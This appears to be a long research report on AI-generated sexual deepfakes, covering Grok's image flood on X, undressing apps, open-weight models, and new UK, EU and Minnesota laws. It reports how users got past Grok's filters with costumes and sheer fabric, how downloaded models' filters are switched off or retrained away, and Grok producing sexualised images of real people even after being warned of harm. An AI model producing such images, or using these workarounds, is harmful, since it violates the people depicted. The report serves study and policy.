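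None of these counts shows how many pictures depicted a real person who hadn't consented. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine consent. Some users put themselves in bikinis, as Musk did, and some of the people shown may have been invented. The share of abusive pictures was surely large, given how many requests were replies to other people's posts, but nobody can calculate it from these samples.

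### What xAI changed

X first restricted the Grok account's image generation to paying users. AI Forensics found that verified users, who pay, had made 22% of the pictures before the change and made virtually all of them afterwards. If verified users had kept requesting pictures at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the paywall would have cut the total by 78%. But it did not stop paying users from generating images that undressed real people.

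About six days later, the company restricted the content itself. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that the Grok account would no longer alter pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. Grok would also stop generating images of real people in such clothing where that is illegal. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website.

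AI Forensics found that people in minimal attire appeared in around half of the account's pictures in late December and in fewer than 10% on 13 and 14 January. Most of that fall came before X announced the second restriction, so xAI had probably tightened the model without saying so. The paywall may also have changed who requested pictures and what they asked for.

#### Five weeks in February and March

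The best evidence on what remained comes from Fontana and colleagues, who sampled Grok's public replies from 19 February to 27 March. X had refused the request they made under EU law for research data, so they used ten accounts to load the replies page at random times. They counted a conversation only if a user explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok produced it. An AI model picked out likely cases from 50,041 image conversations, and a person then checked each likely case.

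They confirmed 1,526 cases, or 3.05%. Excluding the 57 in which the requester claimed to be the person shown lowers the share to 2.94%. They couldn't retrieve the pictures from another 1,436 conversations. If all of those had been abusive, the share would have been 5.8%.

This 3% and CCDH's 65% measure different things, so they don't show that the restrictions removed 95% of the abuse. CCDH counted every picture of a person in swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues counted only cases with a sexual request about a real person. AI Forensics used one definition throughout, so its figures allow a fairer comparison, and they show a fall of about four fifths.

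The remaining cases suggest how people got around the block. Only 5.2% involved a request for swimwear, while 28.4% involved a sexualised costume, such as a bunny or maid outfit. Some users asked for transparent fabric, a different pose or a few open buttons. Without a sample from before January, Fontana and colleagues can't show that people switched from bikinis to costumes, but a filter built around particular garments would produce this pattern. They recommend checking the source photo, the whole conversation and the result together, since many edits look harmless on their own.

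Nine accounts made 20.3% of the confirmed requests, about 34 each in the sample alone. Suspending those accounts would have been far easier than improving the filter.

### Whether the abuse moved elsewhere

Grok's app and website were already making more explicit material before X restricted the public account. WIRED and AI Forensics reported on 7 January that the app and website could produce full nudity and sexual acts. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation had found that people had used the app to generate sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

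They remained open afterwards. On 19 January AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. This proves that users could still make such pictures, but we can't tell from it how often they did, because a mostly sexual sample can hardly represent everything people ask Grok.

Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot. OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) records the result as an AI incident. The Reuters text on LexisNexis says Grok made sexualised pictures even after the reporters warned it that the people shown were vulnerable or would be humiliated. It also confirms that Grok's public account was no longer posting such images in large numbers. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After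 xAI Pledge* reports that WIRED later found explicit fakes of famous women among the public creations on Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, and that xAI removed the links WIRED had found.

People could also use other companies' generators. Ding and colleagues cite WIRED's finding that users had used ChatGPT and Gemini to strip women in photos down to bikinis. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, found posts on X asking readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes, and argues that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok.

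Nobody seems to have counted private generation before and after January, so the total may have fallen much less than the public count. Moving the abuse out of public replies still matters to the engineer. A stranger who makes a fake of her in an app has to decide to post it, and her colleagues don't find it under her conference photo, though she is also less likely to learn that it exists.

### Removing 6,700 pictures an hour

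Tools that rely on the person depicted to act had one unusual advantage in this episode. The picture usually appeared under her own post, so she could find, save and report it, but she couldn't have stopped it from appearing.

#### Hash lists

X already used hash matching. AI Forensics notes that X's risk reports to the EU describe a connection to StopNCII.org. No hash list could contain a picture that Grok had made seconds earlier, so matching would have caught almost none of the 6,700 pictures an hour when they first appeared. Matching could only help later, if someone reposted a picture that had been added to a list.

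xAI did have one advantage over an ordinary host, because its own account had posted every picture. It could have computed the hashes of all the sexualised ones and shared them with other sites, without waiting for anyone to submit them. This would have helped to contain copies that had left X.

#### Labels

An account called Grok posted each picture in reply to a visible request, so a label could not have made the origin clearer. Maddie was horrified anyway, and the strangers who asked for the pictures already knew they were AI-generated. A watermark would have been useful only after someone saved a picture and reposted it without the thread.

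#### A 48-hour removal duty

Suppose that Grok posts *r* sexualised pictures an hour, that people immediately report a share *q* of them, and that X removes each reported picture *T* hours after it appears. After *N* hours, with *N* at least as large as *T*, the number still online is

*r* × [*N* − *q*(*N* − *T*)].

The table assumes that Oh's rate of 6,700 pictures an hour lasts for nine days, which gives 1,447,200 pictures. The reporting shares are invented. The last row assumes no reports and a restriction that stops four fifths of the pictures from being made, in line with AI Forensics' measurements.

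| What happens | Online after nine days | Share of the original total |
|---|---:|---:|
| People report 10%, X takes 48 hours | 1,334,640 | 92% |
| People report 10%, X takes 2 hours | 1,303,820 | 90% |
| People report everything, X takes 48 hours | 321,600 | 22% |
| People report everything, X takes 2 hours | 13,400 | 1% |
| Nobody reports, the model makes 80% fewer | 289,440 | 20% |

Faster removal makes little difference if few people report. Even if everyone reports immediately and X always meets the deadline, more fakes are online than if xAI restricts the model and nobody reports. Only very fast removal with perfect reporting leaves fewer fakes online than restricting the model, and even then every picture is public for two hours.

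The calculation also favors removal by assuming that every picture counts as intimate under the law, although X could argue that a picture of a woman in a bikini doesn't. At one minute each, processing 6,700 reports an hour would keep about 112 moderators busy around the clock. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

The restriction looks somewhat more effective here than it was, because the paywall, the new filter, the public anger and the first investigations all came within about two weeks, and some users would have lost interest anyway. But a filter also acts on pictures that nobody would have reported, and xAI was well placed to run one because its systems had the request, the source photo and the result before anyone else saw them. The Times reporters used two AI models to find the sexualised pictures after publication,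 and xAI could have used similar models to block pictures before publication.

### xAI's defence

In January, Musk blamed the users. He wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. According to TechSpot, X told journalists that it removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police. xAI's terms also make users responsible for what they generate. xAI sent a stock reply, "Legacy Media Lies", when Reuters asked about its own tests.

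The tone had changed by November 2026, when SpaceXSI, SpaceX's AI subsidiary and one of the companies states are suing over Grok, called sexual content involving minors abhorrent and said that explicit pictures of real people made without their consent had no place in Grok either. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes the company's claim that "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the tool and that it had acted promptly to tighten protections.

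"Bad actors" who find a way around safeguards is a poor description of users who typed "put her in a bikini" and got what they asked for. Those users still chose to ask, and prosecuting the worst of them would be reasonable. AI Forensics also accepts that no filter stops everything. But the response does not look prompt. Grok's account posted its apology about the two girls on 28 December, eleven days before the first restriction and seventeen before X announced the second.

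Critics say the weak safeguards were deliberate. In January, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI that it had designed some of the chatbot's behaviour as "a feature, not a bug" (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2026, *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*). The marketing of Spicy Mode supports this for adult content in general. It is harder to establish from outside whether anyone at xAI intended people to undress strangers in images, though the courts may get internal documents that settle it.

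### Cases that treat the company as a host

Ofcom is investigating X under the Online Safety Act, which requires a host to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it swiftly. These duties are broader than the hash-matching measure, which wasn't yet in force. The law firm Katten explains that AI-generated content users share on a social network counts as user content, just as a photograph does.

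Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, narrows the case to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom had found that accounts could view some age-restricted pornography on X without proving their users were adults. After X fixed this, Ofcom set aside the child-protection duties without making findings on them. Nine months after opening the case, it had not issued a provisional notice, the formal step before any fine. It aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

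The Act is weaker against a chatbot that isn't part of a social network. According to Katten, it doesn't cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot itself, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Grok's app can generate pornography, so that exclusion doesn't apply to it, but Ofcom's investigation is about X.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services create. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), a platform must also send the Commission a special risk report before it introduces a feature with a critical impact on those risks. The Commission is investigating whether X did so for Grok. This duty applies to X as a host, but X would have had to meet it before Grok generated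 any images on the platform.

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X was required to assess it. If the Commission agrees, other platforms will find it harder to add a generator and disclaim responsibility for its output. The case was still undecided on 3 December.

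According to AI Forensics, this approach was limited because the DSA did not cover Grok's separate website and app in January. The company could therefore reduce its legal risk on X while offering the same abilities elsewhere.

### Cases that treat it as the maker

American authorities have mostly pursued the company for building and selling Grok. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later sent xAI a cease and desist letter covering both the creation and the distribution of the pictures. The 35 attorneys general also treated the company as both generator and host. According to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, they asked xAI to make Grok incapable of producing such pictures, delete the existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let everyone on X decide whether Grok may edit their content.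 The last demand would have been the simplest way to help the engineer. A performer called Mikomi told Bloomberg that blocking Grok's account and posting a refusal had both failed.

Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November 2026 under their consumer protection laws, naming SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI among the defendants. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to push a lagging product to millions of new users. The suits concern how the companies designed and marketed Grok, so the states don't have to show that X was slow to remove a particular picture.

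That choice probably also has to do with Section 230's protection for websites that carry users' posts. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who represents victims of online sex crimes, argued in January that the protection shouldn't apply because Grok creates the picture itself rather than passively publishing it. The companies could reply that the user supplied the photo and the idea. Goldberg's argument seems stronger, since the user typed a few words and xAI's model generated everything that made the picture abusive. No ruling in the Grok cases has decided the point yet.

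Private plaintiffs make a similar claim about design. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports that a class action filed on 23 January in a federal court in California alleges that xAI knew the danger to women and girls and left out safeguards that would have prevented thousands of fakes. Vergnolle also mentions a suit, covered by The Guardian in September, that accuses xAI of training its model on child sexual abuse material. These remain allegations. Any damages would depend on what Grok made rather than how quickly X took it down, which would give the company a reason to fix the generator first.

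## Downloadable models and undressing apps

xAI could restrict Grok because every request went through its own servers. If the engineer's former colleague downloads an open-weight model instead, his request never leaves his computer, and no company has a chance to refuse it.

### What the person holding the files can change

A company that runs a closed service can refuse a user's request and suspend their account. If a user finds a way around one of the company's checks, the company can fix that check for everyone at once.

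A downloaded model is mainly a large file of numbers, called weights, which a program uses to turn a request into a picture. The safety filter is usually separate software. Stability AI included one when it released the first version of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, but users could switch it off in the code (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Video Deepfake Abuse*). Stability AI couldn't recall the copies users had downloaded.

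Users can also change what the model knows, most often with the small add-on called a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Image models store most of their weights in large grids. Ordinary retraining changes every number in a grid *W*, whereas a LoRA leaves *W* alone and adds a correction made from two much thinner grids:

*W′* = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If *B* is 1,000 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 1,000, the add-on holds 16,000, or 1.6% as many. Because the add-on is so small, it takes little computation to train and is easy to share. If all the training photos show the engineer, the add-on makes the model more likely to generate images of her.

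The add-on contains no picture of her, so image hashes can't detect it. A model-sharing website could use a cryptographic hash to block new uploads of a file it had deleted, but only if the file hadn't been changed.

### 35,000 models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, has the largest count of these add-ons. It collected the public records of every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a model hub (a website where people share AI models). It found 34,439 models, which were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four fifths carried the LoRA tag. Some creators reported using as few as 20 photos to make a model.

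Hawkins and colleagues also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger, general-purpose hub. They judged that 2,083 were meant to depict a real person, and 96% of those depicted women.

These are counts of files, and nobody knows how many pictures people made with them or how many of those pictures were sexual. Ding and colleagues describe most of the 35,000 as sexual, but in the Oxford data only 14.5% had the tag "sexy" and 0.2% had "nude". The share of models made for sexual pictures is probably higher than these tags suggest, because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags.

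The engineer isn't a celebrity, so she is unlikely to appear in that count. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a section of the anonymous forum 4chan where users post a photo and ask others to make it sexual. They identified 24,105 AI-generated sexual pictures and videos in 41 days of threads from early 2026. They estimate that 55.8% showed people who weren't celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research.

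That comparison overstates the change, since some of the earlier research covered MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrities. The software that distinguished celebrities from ordinary people was right on only 88% of the test images. But the study shows that ordinary women are common targets where the rules permit it. Cui and colleagues add that pictures of ordinary people were rarely posted outside the thread where they first appeared, so the women shown may never learn of them.

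Newer models can also work from a single photo, without any add-on. Keeping only one portrait online therefore gives the engineer little protection, and a hub that deletes every likeness add-on mainly protects famous people. This explanation fits the forum data, in which the base model with the most shared add-ons produced 36.4% of the fully generated celebrity images but only 18.2% of the others.

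Open-weight models produced most of the AI-generated content on the forum. A commercial detector attributed 42.4% of the fully generated images to Stable Diffusion models, and two thirds of the videos to a single open-weight family. Such detectors estimate the source from traces in the picture, so the exact shares are uncertain.

### Undressing apps as a business

Someone who doesn't want to run a model at home can pay an undressing app. In July 2024, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues went through 20 of these sites step by step and recorded what each one offered and how it charged (*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, 2025). For ethical reasons, they uploaded no photos, so their results describe what the sites advertised.

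Nineteen of the 20 apps specialised in undressing women. Only half mentioned that the customer should have the consent of the person shown, and fewer asked the customer to confirm it. Half also offered to depict the person in a sexual act.

Five sites let their highest-paying customers connect other software to the service. According to an article published by USENIX, a computing association, this lets people open their own undressing sites without building the technology. Closing one site may therefore leave the service behind it running. Most of the sites also have affiliate programmes, according to the same article, with commissions of up to 50% for people who bring in customers.

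*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) found 3,683 posts and comments mentioning an undressing app in six Reddit forums about sexual AI content between June and November 2025. Two thirds contained a referral link, which typically earns the person posting it free credits, and only one mentioned consent.

Estimates of the trade's size measure different things. The table draws on Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* and on *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). Ding and colleagues are the source for Indicator's income figure and for the estimates from Graphika and the Tech Transparency Project.

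| Who counted | Date | What they counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika | September 2023 | 34 providers | Over 24 million visitors in a month |
| Indicator | July 2025 | Undressing apps | Over $36 million in income |
| Tech Transparency Project | January 2026 | 55 apps in Google's store, 47 in Apple's | 705 million downloads, $117 million in revenue |
| ISD | Winter 2025–26 | 181 sites | Over 40 million visitors a month |

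The visitor totals probably count many people more than once, because customers try several sites. The app-store figures cover any app that *can* undress someone, so many of the downloads may have been for ordinary photo editing. ISD found prices from about $1 a picture, while Cui and colleagues cite one as low as six cents. At those prices, $36 million would pay for between 36 million and 600 million pictures, although some of that money goes to videos and unused credits.

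Some freelancers sell AI-made sexual content as a service. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 offers of such content on Fiverr, a freelancing site, and judged that 87.6% broke the site's rules. Some sellers offered to train custom sexually explicit models. More than half of the sellers aimed their services at OnlyFans, so some buyers may have wanted pictures of themselves or of invented women.

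### The companies the trade depends on

Ding and colleagues map eleven kinds of technology behind AI-generated intimate images, from training data to payment. Many thousands of people make the images, but they rely on a few large companies at several points.

| What the trade needs | Main companies | Evidence of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Model hubs | Civitai, Hugging Face | Almost every model on an archive popular with 4chan users came from one of these two |
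| Hosting and delivery | Amazon, Cloudflare | They serve 62 of the 85 undressing sites that Indicator reviewed |
| Sign-in | Google | 53 of the same 85 sites use its login button |
| Search | Google, Microsoft, Yahoo | Search brings 25% of visits to the ten largest sites, according to ISD |
| Social media and advertising | YouTube, X, Reddit, Meta | More than 5.7 million visits came from mainstream social platforms |
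| App stores | Apple, Google | Both listed dozens of apps in January 2026 |
| Payment | Card companies, Apple, Google | Many sites show familiar card logos |

The sites depend on some of these companies more than others. A site that loses Google's login button can ask customers for an email address instead. Removing the sites from search results would matter more because newcomers would have a harder time finding them, but it wouldn't stop people who go to them directly. Direct visits made up 52.4% of visits to the ten largest sites.

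Blocking payments looks like the strongest way to put pressure on these sites because they exist to make money. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked the big card and payment companies to refuse sellers of these tools. However, ISD found that sites often display card logos while sending the payment through a cryptocurrency intermediary. Most undressing bots on the messaging app Telegram accept the app's own currency, Telegram Stars. Customers can buy Stars through Apple's and Google's app stores, so Apple and Google could still apply pressure that a bank can't.

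### What happened under pressure

#### Model hubs

Hawkins and colleagues found that, at the end of 2024, the model hub Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people but not models that could make them. An uploader could therefore comply by choosing modest sample pictures for such a model. Hugging Face had stricter rules on consent but seemed to enforce them mainly after complaints.

In spring 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new laws, Civitai banned all models of real people. The news site 404 Media called this a major blow to the makers of AI-made intimate images. Users then saved more than 5,000 of the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests, according to Kamachee and colleagues.

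The move was incomplete, since 5,000 is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted. But committed users could also turn to an archive site. Cui and colleagues found 1,451 links on 4chan to models described as sexual, and 98.7% led to that site. A hub had deleted 63% of the site's models at least once, but people could still download them.

Medeiros and colleagues suggest that Civitai's ban also pushed the sharing of models onto 4chan, where mentions of such resources rose briefly in July and August 2025. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they can't show how much sharing happened before it. The rise is weak evidence of displacement, but users' comments are better evidence. One user wrote that since the ban "we had to make private new ones".

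#### Sites and forums

In February 2018 Reddit banned a face-swapped pornography forum with more than 90,000 subscribers. Many of them moved to MrDeepFakes, so the ban helped build a larger community there. The site had over 650,000 users by the time it closed in May 2025.

MrDeepFakes closed because a company it depended on permanently withdrew its service and the site lost its data. No court order or removal request had as much effect. Some former users surely went elsewhere, and Medeiros and colleagues cite research in which users moved to other platforms after sites closed. Medeiros and colleagues also saw 4chan users arranging to share their most extreme material in encrypted groups, partly because the users believed American law didn't cover those groups.

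#### App stores

Apple and Google removed dozens of undressing apps after press coverage in January 2026. ISD could still easily find such apps in both stores that March, but by June the same searches no longer returned them. This suggests repeated outside checks work better than a single exposé, although a developer may have relisted an app under a blander description.

Apple can also influence general chatbots. It threatened to remove Grok from its store over sexualised deepfakes, according to an NBC News report that Ding and colleagues cite.

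#### Lawsuits

Ding and colleagues also cite two legal actions from June 2025. Meta sued the company behind a network of undressing apps, and San Francisco's city attorney announced that ten sites had shut down. ISD still identified 181 sites the following winter, so the closures can only have removed a small part of the trade. ISD also found more than 600 identical advertisements for undressing tools that ran on Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025. Meta's advertising checks had clearly missed them, but some may have appeared before Meta sued, so they don't show that the suit failed.

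#### Referral rewards

One undressing app changed its terms in October 2025 to let it cancel rewards and remove users' credits. Mentions of the app in the Reddit forums then fell sharply, and many of the rest were complaints. Some users switched to rival apps. This is a single case, and the company acted for its own reasons, but it suggests that much of the promotion depends on small payments. A payment company or Telegram could make those payments harder.

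#### How much displacement matters

The evidence of displacement comes mostly from people who already belonged to a forum and knew where to look next. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may give up if the app isn't in the app store or on the first page of search results. Kamachee and colleagues point to online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. The comparison is imperfect because undressing apps have no legal equivalent to buy instead, but it supports the idea that inconvenience discourages many people, even if determined ones can get around it.

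### Safeguards that model providers can build in

#### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove sexual images from the training data so that the model never learns to generate them well. The best evidence comes from three generations of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained the first on a huge web collection that included pornography and some child sexual abuse material. It filtered out adult content for the second, released in November 2022, and users complained that the model generated nudity and celebrities badly. It then seems to have put sexual content back into the training data for the third, SDXL, released in July 2023.

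Kamachee and colleagues counted the altered versions of each that people had shared on Civitai.

| Generation | Adult content filtered out? | Sexual versions | Sexual versions per 100 others |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | Apparently not | 19,015 | 69 |

The number of sexual versions fell about two-hundredfold, from 37,075 for the first generation to 186 for the second, but this exaggerates the effect of filtering. The ratios imply that the first generation also had about 80 times as many non-sexual versions as the second, which few people adopted for any purpose. Relative to non-sexual versions, sexual versions fell by a factor of about 2.5. The filter may explain part of the second generation's unpopularity, so its true effect probably lies between the two figures.

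Filtering training data can also fail. The developer of the dominant open-weight video model on 4chan reported filtering out sexual content, but described the process in only one sentence, so outsiders can't tell what went wrong. With enough further training, anyone can make a model generate nudity even if its original training data contained none. They can then share the modified model so that others don't have to repeat the training.

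When Stability AI released its filtered model, people already had the unfiltered one on their computers and kept using it. A filter protects most when it is in the first open model with a new ability. It is probably too late for that with realistic short videos.

#### Removing the ability after training

Developers can also try to remove a finished model's ability to draw nudity, which researchers call unlearning. With most current methods, a cleverly worded request or a little retraining can bring the ability back. A method published in 2025 kept it from returning for up to 2,500 steps of retraining on sexual pictures, while the model could still learn from harmless ones. That would stop a casual user, but not necessarily someone willing to train for longer.

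#### Refusing edits of real people

Safeguards work best on closed services. In 2022, OpenAI kept its DALL-E 2 image generator on its own servers, blocked explicit requests and celebrity names, and checked requests and pictures. Researchers still got it to produce some sexual content, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it to make intimate images of real people at scale. Revealing pictures also became much rarer in Grok's public replies after xAI restricted Grok.

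Filters that block forbidden words offer no protection when users control the software. Ding and Suresh explain that these filters also don't stop undressing apps, which need only a photo and no typed request. The apps' owners don't want to refuse customers, since their business is selling fake nude images.

#### Checking a model before release

An ordinary safety test checks whether a model makes forbidden pictures when prompted. For an open-weight model, this misses the main danger, which is that people will alter the model after they download it. A useful test would measure how much work it takes to retrain the model on sexual pictures.

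Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video models and wrote to the developers. None of the developers reported such a test or described a staged release, in which a company first offers the model on its own servers, watches how people misuse it, and publishes the weights later. Half of the models had licences that prohibited intimate images made without consent. Such a licence may help in court, but it doesn't prevent people from making these images on their own computers.

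Model hubs can check uploads as well. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on either hub that were built to produce photorealistic pictures of minors. They did find many models of adult women at the time, and the contrast suggests that a hub can enforce a rule when it checks files before publishing them.

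Hawkins and colleagues propose that hubs demand evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real adult. They also suggest banning repeat offenders. One user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models, almost 3% of the total. Refusing a file at upload is more effective than deleting it later, when strangers already have copies.

### The case for open release

People can run open-weight models privately, adapt them to their own work and study how they behave, all without a company's permission. Researchers need that access to test safeguards, including the unlearning methods above. Open release also keeps a few large firms from controlling image generation. Kamachee and colleagues blame particular developers for foreseeable harm, but they argue for safer releases rather than a ban on open models.

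Strict rules would be hardest on the developers most likely to obey them. A university group may not be able to afford the servers and user monitoring for a staged release, while an anonymous uploader will ignore the requirement. Filtering out all nudity also makes a model less useful to artists and to adults who want sexual pictures of themselves or of invented people. Stability AI's apparent return to unfiltered data shows that developers may lose users if they filter and their competitors don't.

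Yet identifiable companies, not anonymous uploaders, trained the models that people use most for this abuse, and the add-ons depend on those models. A rule for the developers of the most capable and widely used models could therefore reach the main source without burdening every student who shares an experiment. It could require them to filter their training data, test how easily retraining undoes the filter, and publish the results. It would not affect models already in circulation, so the former colleague could keep using any he has already downloaded.

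The objection is much weaker for undressing apps. Some adults may want to undress pictures of themselves, but operators who advertise undressing women and don't ask whose photo a customer has uploaded can't claim to serve mainly those adults.

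## Bans on tools that make intimate images: the UK, the EU and Minnesota

In 2026 the UK, the EU and Minnesota each passed a law against supplying AI tools that make intimate images. All three laws cover an ordinary undressing app, but they differ widely on general tools that people can misuse. The British offence depends on what a tool appears to be for. The EU ban also takes into account what a tool can do and how well its provider has guarded against misuse. In Minnesota, a company can break the law whenever someone uses its product to make a realistic nude of a real person.

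### The British offence

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so the offence can cover a website, a Telegram bot or a file of model weights. It also covers things that merely facilitate creating such images, which probably includes a LoRA trained for that purpose.

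Holder, a partner at the law firm KANGS, explains that a purported intimate image looks like a photo or film of a person, appears to show an adult, and shows them in an intimate state. A separate offence covers generators of child sexual abuse images, including possession of one, and carries up to five years in prison.

Prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the supplier made or supplied the tool for creating fake nudes. They don't have to prove that the supplier wanted anyone to create one. An operator who advertises that an app undresses women therefore gains little by calling it a fashion tool in the terms of service.

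The supplier has a defence if it can prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to stop people using the tool without the consent of the person shown. Consent matters only to this defence, so an app that let people undress only pictures of themselves would still be a generator. Its owner would have to prove that the app's checks were good enough, perhaps by showing that it compared each photo with a live picture of the customer.

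Other defences cover criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom's online safety work. There is no specific defence for academics, so a researcher who retrains a model on sexual pictures to test its safeguards would have to argue that the work helps prevent crime, or that she took all reasonable steps to stop others from misusing the retrained model.

The maximum sentence is three years. If a company commits the offence, directors and managers who agreed to it or connived at it are guilty too.

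The Act doesn't mention general-purpose models. A company that sells an image editor for holiday photos, and blocks requests for nudes, is probably not supplying it "for use as" a generator. But if the company learned that thousands of customers were using the editor to undress strangers in photos and did nothing, a reasonable person might conclude that it was. In October the Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), guidance to help the police apply the new sections. The guidance is non-statutory, so the courts will still have to decide how the reasonable-person test applies to general models.

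The offence could also apply to the engineer's former colleague. If he trains a LoRA on her photos to make nudes of her, he has made a thing for that use and could be guilty before he generates any images. If he downloads a ready-made model, he has probably neither made nor supplied anything, but using it to create a nude of her is a crime under the earlier law.

### The EU ban

The European Union added its ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the European Commission had not proposed the ban. The Council, which represents national governments, added it in March 2026, and the European Parliament added a similar one at the same time. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

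The ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A provider may not put such a system on the market in either of these cases:

- making this material is what the system is for
- people can foreseeably and repeatedly make it "without requiring significant technical modification", and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards

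The second case matters most for general tools, because the provider has to show that its safeguards are good enough, and forbidding the pictures in its terms doesn't relieve it of responsibility.

The recitals, which explain the law's aims, give examples of these safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, detecting abusive accounts and acting on reports. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report. A provider isn't in breach just because one user gets past a good filter, but it probably is if a trick keeps working for months after someone reports it.

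Under the recitals, a system designed to make intimate pictures, such as an undressing app, should also have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. Many of the apps that Gibson and colleagues examined didn't mention consent.

#### Bikinis and private users

The ban covers images that show genitals, the pubic area, the anus, exposed buttocks or exposed female breasts. Its recitals exclude partly nude pictures that reveal none of these, so a picture of the engineer in a bikini would usually fall outside it. Much of what Grok's public account posted in January 2026 would have been lawful under this ban, but the full nudity that people made with Grok's app and website would not have been.

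The ban also doesn't cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or edits that don't expose more of the body, such as sharpening a real nude photo or replacing its background. These limits protect medical imaging, art and ordinary editing. But someone who uses AI to improve a stolen intimate photo before posting it doesn't break this particular rule.

Using a system is illegal only if the *deployer* uses it to make the prohibited material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover the former colleague at his home computer, and the police would have to rely on national criminal law. It would cover a freelancer who sold fake nudes.

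Breaches can bring the AI Act's top tier of penalties, according to ComplexDiscovery. These are higher than the fines for failing to watermark pictures.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, accepts in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the harm is real, but argues that lawmakers rushed the ban and ignored the AI Act's own process for reviewing Article 5. It also objects that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU. A European developer could therefore block its undressing app in the EU and still sell it to people elsewhere.

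### Minnesota's law

Minnesota was the first American state to ban undressing technology outright, while California and Texas have passed laws aimed at operators of undressing services, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law (New State AI Deepfake Law)*. Of the 198 Minnesota lawmakers who voted, 197 supported the ban, which took effect on 1 August 2026.

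The Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606* forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service to let a user "nudify" a picture with it, or to do so for the user. To nudify a picture is to alter or generate it so that

- it shows an intimate part that an original picture of an identifiable person didn't show
- it is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part is theirs

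Minnesota's law also bans advertising or promoting these services. That could apply to people who post referral links to undressing apps on Reddit. Neither the British offence nor the EU ban mentions them.

The person depicted can sue for up to three times the damage suffered, plus punitive damages. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. If an app made twenty versions of the engineer's portrait, the penalty could reach $10 million.

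The ban has no exception for consent and no defence for a company that took reasonable precautions. It exempts only tools that require "technical skill", meaning that a human creator has to apply substantial skill and judgment in shaping the result. Companies can therefore still sell ordinary photo-editing software that a skilled person could use to paint a nude by hand.

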